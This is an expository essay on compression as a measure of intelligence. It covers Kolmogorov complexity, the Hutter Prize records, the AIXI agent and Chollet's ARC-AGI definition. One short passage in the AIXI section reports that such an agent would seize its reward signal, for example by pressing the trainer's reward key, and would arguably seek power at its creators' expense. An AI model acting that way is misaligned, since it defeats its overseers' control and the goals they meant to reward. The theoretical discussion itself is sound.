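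The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities, here 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and it takes about −log₂ 0.081 bits to pick out an interval that wide. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the number of bits for a message is the sum of the bits for its symbols. According to *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026), arithmetic coding comes within a couple of bits of this total for long messages.

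When a predictor is used to compress a message, both wrong guesses and overconfidence make the compressed message longer. For example, a predictor might guess each symbol in a message of 1,000 yes/no symbols with 90 per cent confidence and be right 90 per cent of the time. The 900 correct guesses take 0.152 bits each, or 137 bits in all, and the 100 wrong ones take 3.32 bits each, or 332 bits. The total is 469 bits, compared with 1,000 if each symbol is stored as one bit. A second predictor that is right equally often but guesses with 99 per cent confidence would need 677 bits, because each of its mistakes takes 6.64 bits.

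One can also turn a compressor into a predictor by adding "yes" to the end of the message and measuring how much the compressed file grows, then doing the same with "no". If an addition makes the file c bits longer, the compressor has in effect given it a probability of 2⁻ᶜ.

Language models are usually trained to reduce the same quantity, the average number of bits (or an equivalent unit) needed to encode the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training a language model therefore makes it a better compressor, even if nobody uses it to compress files.

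To recover the message, the decoder needs the predictor as well as the 469 bits. If the predictor takes 600 bits to write down, the total is 1,069 bits, which is longer than the uncompressed message. A message of a million similar symbols would take about 469,000 bits, and the 600-bit predictor would add little to the total.

### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. In the Hutter Prize's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, Hutter gives the example of a thousand digits beginning 14159. Someone who recognizes them as digits of pi can store a short program that generates them and use it to predict the next digit, while someone who takes them for random has to store them all and cannot predict the next one.

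Most strings have no short description, because there are far fewer short strings than long ones. At most about one file in 256 can be compressed by a byte or more. The choice of programming language changes the length of a string's shortest description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator from one language to the other.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, and Mahoney gives a short proof. Suppose such a program existed. A second program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is at least 10,000 bits. The second program would be much shorter than 10,000 bits, which is a contradiction, because no program that short can print that string. Contestants can therefore find ever shorter programs but can never prove that they have found the shortest. Mahoney also gives the example of a billion zero bytes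 encrypted with the key "foobar". The file has a very short description, but it looks like noise to anyone without the key.

Kolmogorov complexity counts the whole program, and a fair contest has to do the same. Otherwise a contestant could hide the text inside the decompressor and submit an empty archive. Hutter divides the total into two parts:

total length = length of the model + log₂(1 / probability that the model gives the data)

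A very simple model has a short description, but encoding the data with it takes many bits. A model that has memorized the data leaves nothing more to encode, but its description is about as long as the data. According to Hutter, the model with the smallest total length gives the best predictions of future data.

### The prize and its record

Hutter Prize contestants have to compress enwik9, a file containing one billion bytes of English Wikipedia. Until 2020 the prize used a file a tenth of that size. The rules add the size of the compressor to the size of the archive it produces, and the archive must reproduce enwik9 exactly, without using any other file or the internet. The programs may use up to 10 gigabytes of memory and 100 gigabytes of disk space, but no graphics processors, which engineers usually use to train neural networks. The time limit in hours is 70,000 divided by the computer's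 score on a standard speed test, or about 49 hours on one core of the organizers' Intel machine. The rules allow a program that works only on enwik9.

If the new total is a given percentage smaller than the old record, the winner receives that percentage of €500,000. The minimum improvement is 1 per cent, which earns €5,000. Awards don't reduce the nominal fund.

| Date | Entry | Total size in bytes | Award |
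| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2019 | phda9 (starting point) | 116,673,681 | none |
| May 2021 | starlit | 115,352,938 | €9,000 |
| July 2023 | fast cmix | 114,156,155 | €5,187 |
| February 2024 | fx-cmix | 112,578,322 | €6,911 |
| September 2024 | fx2-cmix | 110,793,128 | €7,950 |

These figures come from the Hutter Prize's main page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, which as of April 2026 still listed fx2-cmix, by Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll, as the record. The next winner would have to get below 109,685,197 bytes. Hutter's FAQ page gives an older record of about 116MB and an older time limit of 100 hours. The main page also has an outdated figure of €29,945 for the total paid out. The awards it lists, including four for the smaller file, add up to €37,895, and the difference of €7,950 is the amount of the latest award. Programmers have continued to build on fx2-cmix.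 A later submission, *cmix-obias*, includes a pre-trained correction network whose weights take up 23,002 bytes.

Mahoney also ranks programs on the same file in the *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, which has no prize money. The benchmark counts the decompressor but not the compressor, so fx2-cmix has a slightly smaller total there, 110,351,665 bytes. Programs that break the prize's limits can still be listed. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* gave a size of 89.35MB for one of them, cmix-neif 2.0. That program ran for 49 hours on four processor cores, probably too long for the prize, since the limit for four cores of the Intel machine would be 15 hours.

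### Does good compression require understanding?

Hutter's main argument uses a passage from a Wikipedia article on markup languages with twelve words removed. A reader who knows no English could fill some gaps by noticing which words appear near "documents" elsewhere, and a reader who knows English could fill several more. Filling one gap with the word "two" requires counting the kinds of reference that the sentence then names. An expert could fill the rest. The more a reader understands, the more words an editor can delete without losing information, and a compressor saves space in a similar way.

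Mahoney argues from Turing's test. Suppose a machine could compute the probability that people would produce any given string of text. For a question q, it could then find the probability of each possible answer a:

P(a given q) = P(q followed by a) / P(q)

If the machine chose its answers with these probabilities, the judge could not tell its replies from a person's. This conclusion follows if the machine's probabilities are right for every conversation. But the prize tests one file of encyclopedia articles, and the argument doesn't establish how much closer to intelligence a program comes by compressing that file to 111MB instead of 116MB. Mahoney himself wrote in 2006 that nobody knew whether such a benchmark would lead to AI.

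Much compression requires nothing like understanding. The widely used program gzip replaces repeated strings with references to earlier copies and gives common symbols short codes, but it has no model of grammar. Fabrice Bellard's *NNCP v2* reports that gzip compresses enwik9 to 323MB, so these simple methods remove two-thirds of the file. Hutter's argument has to be about the remaining third, where each further saving is harder to find.

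Mahoney thought that a program able to compress the file as well as a person could predict it would have solved language modelling. In 1950 Claude Shannon had people guess successive letters of English text, and estimated that the text contained between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Mahoney put the true figure near 1, plus about 0.25 for capitals and punctuation. The prize record is 0.89 bits per byte, and a byte is roughly a character. About a quarter of enwik9 is tables, links and other markup. Even if the markup took up no space, the ordinary text would take 1.18 bits per character. On Mahoney's estimate, fx2-cmix already predicts text about as well as a person, although it is far from being able to hold a conversation.

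Hutter can reply with Shannon's lower figure, 0.6 bits per character. At that rate, people could compress enwik9 to 75MB, and the record is still 48 per cent larger. The human estimate is too uncertain to show which of them is right, so it isn't much use for judging when compression has reached human level.

In *The Hutter Prize*, a talk given in January, Fraser (2026) doubted that deep understanding helps in this contest. A program that represented the structure of an argument would need extra code, and Fraser thought it would not save enough bits to make up for that. He pointed out that winning programs often exploit Wikipedia's formatting conventions, and that nobody knows whether they learn syntax, meaning or only formatting. Orav and Knoll list the main changes in *fx2-cmix* as some simple language processing, a new transformation designed for Wikipedia and a new order for the articles.

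Bowery (2024), in *Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll's fx2-cmix Wins 7950€ Hutter Prize Award!*, claimed that the advances were generally applicable, because the prize uses ordinary processors and a very general measure of success. This is plausible for the language processing, which could help with any English text, but much less so for the article order, which is specific to one file.

### Noise and wording

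A lossless compressor has to reproduce every typo and every arbitrary word choice. Someone who has understood an article remembers neither, so the contest seems to reward effort spent on things that don't matter.

Hutter replies that enwik9 contains few errors and that they affect every contestant equally. Some errors are also informative. A writer who types "z" for "y" may be using a German keyboard, and a program could use such slips to infer something about who wrote an article. Adding a list of corrections also makes any lossy compressor lossless.

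Wording takes more bits to encode than spelling. Mahoney estimates that if there are 1,000 ways to express an idea in a sentence, specifying one of them takes about 10 bits. At the record rate of 0.89 bits per character, a sentence of 100 characters takes 89 bits, so the choice of wording would account for 11 per cent of it. By comparison, the prize's winners have reduced the whole file by 5 per cent since 2019. Hutter argues that the ranking of the contestants is still fair because they all have to encode the same wording. But a 1 per cent saving doesn't necessarily reflect better knowledge of the subject, since the program may have learned to imitate the phrasing of Wikipedia's editors.

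Mahoney rejects asking people whether a shortened article has kept what matters, because their judgements would be subjective. Lossless compression avoids this problem by counting every bit equally, whether it encodes punctuation or an important fact.

### A small file in an age of large models

*Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, accepts the theory behind the prize but calls the contest practically irrelevant. Modern AI has improved through huge models trained on huge amounts of text, and the prize's rules exclude both. In the essay's example, a model one terabyte larger than its rival saves an extra 0.01 bits per byte of text, so it would have to compress about 800 terabytes to make up for its size. By this measure, a very capable language model rates as unintelligent because its weights take up far more space than enwik9.

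Contestants can partly avoid the problem by leaving out the weights. The compressor can start with an untrained network, which takes little space to describe, and train it on the file as it goes. It predicts each piece of text, stores it, and only then learns from it. The decompressor repeats the same steps on the text it has recovered, so it builds the same network without receiving it.

He's program tufazip works this way, except that it starts with two trained layers, which take up 4.33MB. It copies them to make a network of twelve layers and 163 million parameters, which keeps learning as it processes the file. The total is 105.39MB, smaller than the prize record, but the program needs two high-end graphics processors for more than a week each to compress and decompress the file. Starting with six trained layers instead of two shrank the text itself to 99.17MB, but the extra weights cancelled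 the gain. The rule worked as Hutter intended, since it kept a better predictor from winning with stored knowledge that took up more space than it saved.

Hutter excludes graphics processors partly because they favour methods that do many identical calculations at once. He limits time and memory because with unlimited computing power a contestant could simply search through all possible programs. He also speculates that if the universe runs on a simple computable rule, a program of a few kilobytes could simulate all of it, find Wikipedia in the simulation and print it. Such a program would compress Wikipedia extremely well without containing a model of English. The limits on computing keep the contest affordable and also rule out programs like this one. Legg and Hutter left such limits out of their definition of intelligence, but a contest that uses compression to look for intelligence needs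 them.

The essay proposes that entrants should instead predict future changes to Wikipedia, with a fixed amount of computing power for making predictions. Nobody could memorize text that did not yet exist, so model size would no longer need to count. Entrants would also receive the current champion's predictions and would score only by improving on them. Hutter prefers to count program length because secret test sets can leak and because they may resemble the training material. A test on future text avoids the first problem and reduces the second, though people would have to run it repeatedly for years.

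The best recent results only partly support the essay's emphasis on scale. By November 2026 tufazip had fallen to thirteenth place in Mahoney's ranking. According to Tom's Hardware, all twelve programs above it combined a neural network with hand-built models. On this file, a network of 267 million parameters did slightly worse than one of 188 million. One gigabyte of text may be too little for a larger network to benefit from its extra parameters.

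### Compression and the ability of language models

In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues explained in detail how prediction and compression are equivalent, and used the predictions of trained language models for arithmetic coding. In July 2026 Greene applied the same general method to the Qwen3 family of language models. This work shows that language models can compress data, but not that compressing better makes a model better at other tasks.

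*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang and colleagues, 2024) is more relevant. It found that how well language models compress outside text correlates closely with their average benchmark scores. This is good evidence that better prediction and wider ability go together in these models, but a correlation can't separate the effect of prediction from that of other factors that increase with it, such as model size.

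The finding also supports the prize less than it seems to, because Huang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted the text without counting the length of the models' weights. The prize counts that length, so it would rank the most able models last. The correlation does not extend to every kind of compressor. The hybrid programs at the top of Mahoney's ranking beat tufazip on Wikipedia, but this is no reason to expect them to answer questions better. Mahoney calls compression of a single file a limited measure of intelligence.

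### Compressing and acting

On the Hutter Prize website, Hutter still defines intelligence in terms of goals, as he did with Legg. He names compression and utility maximization as two key ideas behind a formal version of that definition. The prize tests only compression, which he doesn't claim is the whole of intelligence.

Mahoney went further, writing that Hutter had proved that finding the best behaviour for a rational agent "is equivalent to compressing its observations". James Bowery posted this passage to an internet discussion group under the title *Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence* (2006), and David Kinny objected to it there. Kinny agreed that an agent with exact probabilities for its observations could both maximize its reward and compress those observations as far as possible. But he thought a proof that relied on searching through all possible programs was irrelevant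 to people building machines with realistic resources. Mahoney replied that the prize served "the lesser goal of language modeling" and was not meant to support Hutter's theory of agents.

Calling compression equivalent to intelligence is too strong, even with unlimited resources. The best possible compressor of an agent's observations would provide the best possible forecasts but, like Hawkins's map, no preference between outcomes.

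Wikipedia also leaves out much of what an agent needs. Mahoney grants that nobody learns to swim from words, but adds that no verbal test could detect that someone can't swim. That is a reasonable defence of a contest about language, but it also means that success in the contest is no evidence of physical skills such as swimming.

### Who wants the file to be short?

The evaluator judges fx2-cmix by how short a file it produces. Hutter and the contestants want a short file, but nothing suggests that the program does. It adjusts its internal weights as it reads to improve its predictions, so prediction error is also a training objective inside the program. But it cannot look for an easier text or acquire more memory, and it stops after the last byte. A designer could build a system that chooses what to look at and is motivated by progress in compression, but that motive would be an addition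 to the measure.

The choice of file also reflects what people care about. A compressor that shortens some files must lengthen others, so a program can only be good at compressing some kinds of data, and someone has to choose the kind. Hutter chose Wikipedia as a sample of human knowledge. Mahoney picked English because it is the most widely used language on the internet and in Wikipedia, and admits, "I am biased". Hutter left out pictures and sound because he thought that compressing them would mostly involve modelling physics, not cognition. A billion bytes of earthquake readings would test prediction equally well and might rank the same programs differently.

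Hutter defends even programs tuned to enwik9, arguing that the tuning makes them better suited to "human environments". This is a sensible aim for people who want useful machines, and it makes the prize a measure of how well a program models what people write. The program doesn't have to share any human interest, so the definition still leaves out the system's goals. Ray Solomonoff's universal induction tries to remove the choice of data as well, by considering every computable source of data and giving more weight to the simpler ones.

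## AIXI: one universal predictor, any reward

Ray Solomonoff published universal induction, his method of prediction, in 1964. In 2000 Marcus Hutter combined it with a rule for choosing actions and called the agent AIXI. Prediction and reward are separate parts of Hutter's equation, so AIXI is a good example of what a goal adds to a predictor.

### Predicting with every program at once

In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Marcus Hutter*, Hutter explains universal induction with a sequence of a hundred 1s. Nearly everyone expects another 1, but the sequence could come from a program that prints 1 for ever or from one that prints a hundred 1s and then switches to 0s. Occam's razor favours the simpler explanation. Hutter credits Epicurus with the principle of keeping every explanation that fits the data. Solomonoff combined the two by keeping all the programs but giving the shorter ones more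 weight.

A program's weight is 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves it. Suppose the program that prints 1 for ever is 10 bits long and the one that switches is 20 bits long. The shorter program has 1,024 times the weight. If these were the only candidates, the probability of another 1 would be 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9 per cent. If a 0 appeared, the shorter program would no longer fit, and the longer one would make all later predictions.

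Universal induction does this with every program that can run on some general-purpose computer, known as the reference machine:

M(x) = the sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over every program p whose output begins with x

Here x is the data so far and ℓ(p) is the length of program p. The probability that the next symbol is a 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). The method also works for random data, so if a biased coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the predicted probability of heads settles near 60 per cent after enough tosses. Short programs dominate the sum, so M(x) is close to 2^−K(x), where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the data, as Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) explains.

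No computer can carry out the full sum, but mathematicians can prove limits on its errors. If some program generates the sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a constant multiple of the length of the shortest such program. Leike and Hutter (2015) add in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that changing the reference machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant.

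Nothing in the formula prefers 1s to 0s. People can judge the predictions by their accuracy, but the method contains no final goal.

### The AIXI equation

AIXI works in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action a, and the environment returns an observation o and a numerical reward r. If the current cycle is k and the last one is m, AIXI chooses its action as follows, in the form that *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) prints:

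aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q)

The last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ, where U is the reference machine.

The equation is easiest to read from right to left. Each program q is a possible environment that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. The last sum adds the weights of all the programs that would produce a particular sequence of observations and rewards, including those already received. This sum is Solomonoff's M with actions added.

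The square bracket contains the total reward from now until the end. Each Σ before it averages over what the environment might return, and each max picks the best action available at that point. They alternate because AIXI sees the result of each action before choosing the next. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) compares this with minimax, in which a chess program considers its own best move, then its opponent's best reply, and so on. The arg max at the front returns the first action of the best plan.

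Other papers express the same idea slightly differently. *Quantum AIXI* (2025), for example, averages over environments instead of programs and gives later rewards less weight.

### Two levers and two rewards

A much smaller agent shows how the parts work together. It can pull a left or right lever once, which will either ring a bell or light a lamp. In the 3-bit program A, the left lever rings the bell and the right lever lights the lamp. In the 5-bit program B, the levers do the opposite. The weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the agent gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2.

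| | Left lever | Right lever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that the bell rings | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Expected reward if the bell pays 1 and the lamp pays 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Expected reward if the lamp pays 1 and the bell pays 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The agent's best action is to pull the left lever if the bell brings reward and the right lever if the lamp does. Its beliefs about what each lever does are the same in both cases.

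### What the Legg-Hutter measure counts

Legg and Hutter use the same ingredients to measure the intelligence of an agent π:

Υ(π) = the sum, over all computable environments μ, of 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the measure uses the same reference machine as AIXI, no other agent has a higher weighted average, though some may do better in particular environments.

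The agent that Leike and Hutter call AIXI's "twin sister" gets the lowest score. It uses the same mixture of environments as AIXI, so it starts with the same beliefs, and it plans just as far ahead, but it chooses the actions with the lowest expected reward. If the measure scored agents on their ability to predict, the two would start out with equal scores.

A machine that ignores rewards and only calculates pi may do no better than one that acts at random, however well it understands its surroundings. Leike and Hutter mention a symmetric choice of weights under which an agent that acts at random scores 1/2. An agent that ignores rewards behaves identically in an environment and in a copy where every reward r becomes 1 − r, so its two scores add up to 1. If each environment has the same weight as its copy, the agent's average score is 1/2.

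Since the measure counts only reward, neither it nor AIXI is goal-free, although AIXI's predictor is.

### When reward is part of the prediction

The agent with the levers knew which outcome would be rewarded, but AIXI has to learn this. Reward is part of its input, so every program q has to output rewards as well as observations. For AIXI, the example has four candidate programs, because either lever arrangement can go with either reward rule. If AIXI pulls the left lever, hears the bell and receives a reward of 1, the only candidate that still fits is program A with the rule that rewards the bell.

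The opposite reward assignments are therefore two more hypotheses about the world, and AIXI chooses between them by the same method it uses for everything else. Its final goal, to maximize the sum of the rewards, does not change.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report co-written by Hutter and Legg, points out that AIXI initially treats simple reward functions, like simple environments, as exponentially more likely. Suppose the rule "the bell pays" takes 4 bits to describe and a more complicated rule takes 14. AIXI starts by giving the simple rule 1,024 times as much weight, and a trainer who wants it to follow the complicated one must provide rewards that the simple rule can't explain. Enough evidence can overcome this bias, because AIXI gives every computable rule some weight. The bias favours goals that are easy to describe, and these may not be benevolent.

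A more serious problem is that AIXI pursues the reward signal itself, not what the trainer was trying to reward. If the trainer presses a key to send a reward whenever the bell rings, and AIXI finds a way to press the key, it can collect the reward without ringing the bell. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, cite this sort of concern as a reason to look beyond reward, writing that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose.

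### Putting the goal inside the agent

Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards with a utility function inside the agent, so the environment no longer has to send rewards. The function gives a value to each possible history of actions and observations. The agent still uses the same mixture of environments and chooses the policy with the highest expected value. Other researchers had already proposed particular utility functions for agents like AIXI, including one that makes an agent seek knowledge, but Wyeth and Hutter define a general class of them.

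This comes closer to the orthogonality thesis, because a designer can change the agent's goal without changing its predictor. But it doesn't work for every goal. Suppose an agent receives value only the first time it pulls a lever, and a pull at step t is worth 1 − 1/t, which is 0.5 at step 2 and 0.99 at step 100. The agent can always do better by waiting one more step, but it gets nothing if it never pulls the lever, so there is no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring that a long enough initial part of a history nearly determines the value of the whole history.

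The utility function also depends only on what the agent does and observes. If it assigns high utility to the sound of a bell, a good recording will score as well as a real bell.

Wyeth and Hutter also show that predictions and rewards may not determine the best action. Some programs stop producing output partway through, and the agent has to interpret the missing output. In one example, a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time there is an even chance that the output will end before the reward arrives. Each reward counts half as much as the one before.

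If the end of the output means death, and so no more rewards, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. But the end of the output might mean only that the agent has no prediction. If the agent then assumes the lowest possible reward, which is 1 in this example, it values the risky policy at 4/3. The best action changes although the predictions and the possible rewards are the same. The designer therefore has to decide how the agent should handle missing predictions, as well as what its goal should be.

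### What AIXI never finds out

The reward also affects what AIXI learns. Suppose the left lever works as before, but the right lever now produces a hum whichever program is true. The hum always gives a reward of 0.9, and the agent has 20 pulls.

If the bell gives a reward of 1 and the lamp gives none, the left lever is worth trying. There is a 0.8 chance that the bell will ring, in which case the agent can get a total reward of 20. Otherwise it gets nothing on that pull and goes back to the hum for the other 19, for a total of 17.1. The expected total is 19.42, compared with 18 for choosing the hum every time. The agent pulls the left lever and finds out at once which program is true.

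If the lamp gives the reward instead, trying the left lever is worth only 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 17.1 = 17.68. The agent produces the hum 20 times and ends as uncertain about the left lever as it began. Both agents started with the same predictor and beliefs, but only one learned how the left lever worked.

Genewein and colleagues consider it a strength that AIXI explores when it expects the information to be useful and stops when it knows enough. But this also means AIXI generally doesn't learn the value of actions it never takes. The goal therefore affects which facts AIXI knows, even though its method of learning stays the same.

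The choice of reference machine therefore matters much more for an agent than for a predictor. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so evidence gradually corrects bad starting weights. An agent that wrongly expects harm from the left lever may never touch it, and so never get the evidence that would correct it. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes AIXI as depending "slightly" on the reference machine, but Leike and Hutter later showed that the dependence can be extreme.

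"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" (Leike and Hutter, 2015) starts with any computable policy and builds a reference machine that gives a high weight to one unusual environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 for ever after any departure from it. The paper calls this punishment "hell" and the resulting weights a dogmatic prior. In one version, the unusual environment has a probability of 1/1.1, or about 91 per cent. Departing from the policy is then worth at most about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, so AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. Following the policy never produces evidence against hell, so the probability stays at 91 per cent.

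With a badly chosen reference machine, AIXI can follow a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly. It then does worse than guessing by coin toss, unless it cares only about the very next reward. The choice of machine also affects scores on the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence. One machine can bring AIXI close to the lowest possible score, and another can bring a policy of doing nothing close to the highest. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because it depends on the choice of reference machine.

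They regard these reference machines as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One suggestion is to require that the new machine and an ordinary one can imitate each other with short programs. But someone would still have to choose the ordinary machine, and the dogmatic machine in the example above needs at most four extra bits to imitate the ordinary one.

More exploration can help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. But exploration can also be dangerous. According to Leike and Hutter, one agent that explores enough to overcome a bad prior has to take actions it expects to be extremely damaging.

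Bad priors are compatible with the orthogonality thesis because they don't favour any particular kind of goal, but they make it harder to infer a goal from behaviour. If the bell gives a reward of 1 and the lamp gives 0.2, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior could keep lighting the lamp forever, and an observer might think it wanted light.

### From AIXI to machines that could exist

Armstrong argues that AIXI could pursue any measurable goal, because anyone can turn such a goal into a reward signal for it. AIXI needs infinite computing power, so he then imagines a similar super-agent that has some goal and designs a real-world AI to accomplish it. The super-agent would be intelligent enough to find the most effective design. It is impossible, but that doesn't affect the argument, because the AI it designs would be possible.

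Anyone who rejects the conclusion for some goal has to accept several other claims. One is that a human society could not build an effective machine with that goal, even with strong motivation, enormous resources and a million years. Armstrong calls these claims "extraordinarily strong", and he is right for most goals.

Armstrong's case for impractical agents is fairly good, especially if designers put a utility function inside the agent and choose a sensible reference machine. His argument for physically possible agents is weaker. Even if the super-agent finds the best possible machine for a goal, that machine may not be very intelligent. The best machine for counting the grains of sand on one beach might be an unintelligent robot with good sensors. The argument works only for goals that are hard enough to require high intelligence. Many goals are, particularly if the machine has to overcome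 obstacles and opponents, but the thought experiment does not show that every goal is.

The best design for the machine might also pursue something other than the super-agent's goal but reliably bring that goal about. Bees, for example, make money for a beekeeper without having any interest in money. The machine might still pass Armstrong's informal test for having a goal, as a thermostat does, but passing would not show that it pursued the outcome for its own sake.

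Unlike any physical machine, AIXI also cannot be part of any environment it considers, because those environments are all computable and AIXI is not. A physical agent runs on hardware that its own actions can damage. Recent work has extended the theory to agents that are part of their environment and can reason about other agents like themselves.

Finite agents, the only kind that Wang would count as intelligent, may not have a separate predictor that works with any goal, and even a universal agent can do without one. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes an agent, AIQI, that predicts its future reward directly, using a mixture of reward-predictors instead of a mixture of environments. With the original levers and a reward for the bell, it would predict 0.8 for the left lever and 0.2 for the right. These numbers contain no information about bells or lamps, so they would not help if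 the reward moved to the lamp. An agent with a separate model of the levers could switch immediately.

Another variant, Self-AIXI, avoids exhaustive planning. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that Self-AIXI keeps a mixture of policies and gives more weight to those that best predict its own actions. Genewein and colleagues report that the predictor could in principle do most of AIXI's work. This makes the theory more like modern machine learning, but makes it harder to say which part contains the goal.

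These designs don't undermine the orthogonality thesis, which requires only that an agent can start with any reward. A designer can still train AIQI or Self-AIXI on almost any reward. But the designs show that an agent that can start with any reward can't necessarily exchange one goal for another later.

Limited resources also make it harder to define a single level of intelligence. AIXI can consider every hypothesis whatever its goal, but a finite machine has to ignore most of them, and its goal will influence which ones. A machine that guards a harbour may learn a lot about tides and ships, while one that calculates pi learns mostly about arithmetic. Both could be excellent at their work, but that would not show which was more intelligent.

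Armstrong admits that his results do not "prove" the thesis for agents that people could build, but he thinks they make it more likely. For those agents he relies on other arguments, including the variety of human goals.

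## Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency and the ARC-AGI tests

Legg and Hutter's measure counts the reward an agent collects but not what the agent needed to become good at collecting it. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made that central to his definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argues that high skill shows little about a machine's intelligence, because its developers can produce skill through built-in knowledge or practice.

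His simplest example is a program that stores every situation it meets with a good response, and treats each new situation like the most similar one in its memory. With unlimited practice data, this lookup table could master any video game but would still be useless at the next one. Chollet makes a similar criticism of OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2. It had trained on 45,000 years of play but could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players below champion level found strategies that reliably beat it.

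Like Wang, Chollet thinks that skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines, and he values learning above skill. But he wanted a quantity that researchers could try to maximize, so he defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". He doesn't claim that his definition is the only valid one.

### Tasks, learners and skill programs

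In the formal version, a task produces situations, such as positions in a chess game, and has a scoring function that gives each response a number. The task also gives feedback, which may reveal all, part or none of the score.

The learner, which Chollet calls the intelligent system, writes a skill program that responds to the situations, and it can write a new one after each round of feedback. When training ends, the last skill program responds to a new series of situations without the learner. Its skill is the average total score it would get if the evaluator repeated this test endlessly. On this account, skill is a property of the program and intelligence is a property of the learner. Chollet compares a finished program to a written proof, which is no more intelligent than the ink and paper.

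He measures the cost of learning in bits, using Kolmogorov complexity. The yardstick is the shortest skill program that reaches a chosen threshold of skill, and three quantities are fractions of its length:

- Priors (P) are the part of that program's information that the learner already has at the start.
- Experience (E) is the relevant information that the learner receives in training and that is new to it. A slow learner that has to see a fact three times pays for it three times, while a fast learner pays once.
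- Generalization difficulty (GD) is the part still missing when one combines the learner's initial knowledge with the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training. If nothing is missing, the task requires no adaptation.

The formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ(C) prob(C) × GD / (P + E)]

Here θ is the skill threshold, and ω is the value that the evaluator places on reaching it. C stands for each course of training that brings the learner up to the threshold, and prob(C) is its probability. Courses that end in failure add nothing, so a learner that succeeds only half the time loses about half its score.

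### Three learners and a card game

Suppose the task is a new card game and the threshold is winning 80 per cent of hands, so θ is 0.8. The shortest program that reaches this threshold is 1,000 bits long, and ω is 1. Three learners take the same hundred lessons, and all three always reach the threshold.

The first two learners start with 200 useful bits, such as how to count and take turns. The quick learner absorbs the other 800 bits the first time it sees them. The slow one keeps forgetting, so 1,800 bits are new to it when it sees them. The third learner's programmer built in most of a winning strategy, which left it 100 bits to learn.

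| Learner | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Score for this task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Slow | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Pre-programmed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

All three play equally well, but the quick learner scores twice as high as the slow one and eight times as high as the pre-programmed one. The quick and pre-programmed learners have the same total for priors and experience, because a built-in bit counts as much as a learned one. The pre-programmed learner scores lower because its programmer left it almost nothing to work out.

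This treatment of priors seems right for a program with a built-in strategy, but it penalizes any useful head start. A Spanish speaker who learns Portuguese in three months may get less credit than a Japanese speaker who takes a year. Chollet advises comparing only systems with similar priors, partly because he thinks fully measuring prior knowledge is impractical.

Nobody could fill in the table for a real game, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. The evaluator would also have to know the probability of every possible course of training and average over a scope that may contain infinitely many tasks. Chollet hopes for computable approximations and treats the formula as a guide for research. Another difficulty is that the same learner gets a higher score with a better teacher. Chollet accepts this and says that a better curriculum increases the intelligence a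 system expresses.

Chollet's idea of generalization difficulty also conflicts with a simple version of the compression view. He imagines a learner that sees two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The shortest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true, but this rule fails if the next point is −0.1 and its label is true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearest one gets −0.1 right. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future requires a longer program than the shortest one that fits the data.

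The example doesn't show that longer programs are generally better, because the short rule would have done better if the label of −0.1 had been false. It is also a weak objection to universal induction, which keeps every program that fits the data. Chollet warns against keeping only the behaviour that past tasks required, but a lossless compressor keeps all the past data.

### Who sets the tasks

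Chollet's definition depends on the evaluator's standard in several places. The scoring function is part of the task. Chollet calls the threshold of skill subjective, and the value of one scope of tasks over another "entirely subjective". A task that the evaluator values at zero adds nothing to the system's measured intelligence, however well the system does at it.

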